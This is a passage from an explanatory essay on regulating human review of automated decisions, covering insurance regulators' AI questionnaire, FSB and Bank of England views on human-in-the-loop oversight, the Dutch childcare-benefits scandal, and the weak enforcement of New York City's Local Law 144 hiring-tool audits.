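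Insurance regulators in some states are more specific about what they will ask. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners has been testing a set of questions called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement in 12 states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that state regulators use the supplement to gather evidence about AI during examinations, and that it isn't a certificate, a rating or a law. Some states added it to examinations they had already scheduled, and others sent it out as a separate questionnaire. The pilot was due to run through September, and the commissioners were due to consider adopting a revised version at their fall meeting.

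The insurer completes the supplement itself, so it has the usual weakness of a self-assessment. An examiner could compensate by asking for evidence on a few decisions. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Regulators' Scary Demand on Insurance AI*, Rachel Hor suggests pulling any three claims that AI denied and finding out who reviewed each one, what they checked, and what record shows they questioned the recommendation. An insurer should be able to answer in ten minutes.

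This is a good test of record-keeping, and a company that fails it has a problem. Passing it proves less about whether reviewers catch mistakes, because three cases are far too few to estimate a catch rate and a reviewer can write a convincing note without having read the file. Hor's article is also an opinion piece that relies partly on SR 11-7, which no longer applies. To find out whether reviewers catch mistakes, an examiner would do better to ask for the results of a seeded test and the cases behind them.

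### Officials who doubt the human in the loop

Some supervisors think firms put too much weight on human review. In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that firms' overall accountability matters more than human review (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

Research on rare errors and automation bias gives good reason to doubt human review. The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal is an extreme example of its failure. Software flagged thousands of families as possible fraudsters, many of them innocent, and officials reviewed the flagged applications by hand. Amnesty International found in 2021 that these officials received no explanation of why the software had given a family a high risk score. They therefore lacked the information they needed to disagree with the score.

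Scale makes the problem worse, because nobody could usefully approve each step when an agent runs for hours on its own. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* cites JPMorgan's plans for such agents, though the bank's chief analytics officer said they weren't yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns. In its draft, the FSB accepted that firms with many AI systems may need AI to do some of the monitoring, while people respond to its alerts and stay accountable.

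Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, a named executive answers for each main area of a financial firm, and regulators can penalise that executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. The 2026 Mills Review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) left this regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes the review's expectation that people will gradually move from doing tasks to setting limits and overseeing results. The FCA later published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision of firms.

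An accountable executive has a reason to pay for controls that work, whether a person or a program operates them. For small refunds, the control would probably be a program that blocks duplicates.

Accountability mostly takes effect after the harm. Fining the finance director doesn't recover $200,000 lost in one night or help a customer who couldn't get credit. Accountability also depends on information. At the invented retailer, the finance director could have been fully accountable for refunds all year without knowing that the retry job sent any. A person who approves payments can stop one before it becomes irreversible, and reviewing the retailer's large refunds would take only about 54 hours of reading a month. In credit and employment, the law may also give people a right to human intervention, which a firm can't replace with an executive's signature.

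In its final guidance, issued five months after those remarks, the FSB asks firms to keep human approval for actions that meet a risk trigger. This is compatible with the officials' view, because a senior executive still has to set the triggers and answer for the result. An audit helps that executive whether the reviewers do well or badly. If they catch 90% of seeded errors, the executive has evidence of having taken reasonable steps, but if they catch 28% of the errors hidden in the order record, the executive can no longer rely on them in good faith.

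### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City has required independent audits of some hiring software since July 2023, under Local Law 144. An employer can use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions only if the tool has been audited within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

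The audit measures whether the tool favours some groups. Its main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might face a discrimination claim under other laws. The auditor doesn't have to test whether recruiters notice the tool's mistakes.

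Few employers appear to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. Researchers at Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. In 2024 they reported finding 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. The researchers called these cases "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer has no duty to publish or is ignoring one.

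The state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had received only two complaints in about two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools didn't reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. They couldn't confirm all 17 from outside, but the difference suggests that the department's review wasn't thorough.

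Candidates are also badly placed to complain, because without a notice most can't tell that software ranked them. The penalties are low too, at $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, though they can add up because each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The law's scope matters most for an audit of human control. The law covers a tool only if its output "substantially" assists or replaces a person's judgement. Under the city's narrow interpretation, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can say that recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, decide that the law doesn't apply, and never hire an auditor. No outsider checks that claim before the employer relies on it.

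Employers have an incentive to use a human reviewer in name only, because they can still use that person's presence to avoid the audit. A recruiter who rejects nearly everyone with a low score may be the kind of nominal reviewer that the Amsterdam appeal court identified. Article 22 and California's privacy rules create a similar incentive, since both impose fewer duties on companies when a person decides, though California defines what that person must do.

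The city could close much of this gap by requiring employers who rely on the exemption to keep evidence for it, such as records of what recruiters opened and how their decisions changed when the score changed. Inspectors could then test a random sample of those employers each year, since someone outside the company should sometimes check that the human judgement the exemption depends on exists. Testing all of them would cost more and might not achieve much, given that the city struggled to review 32 websites.
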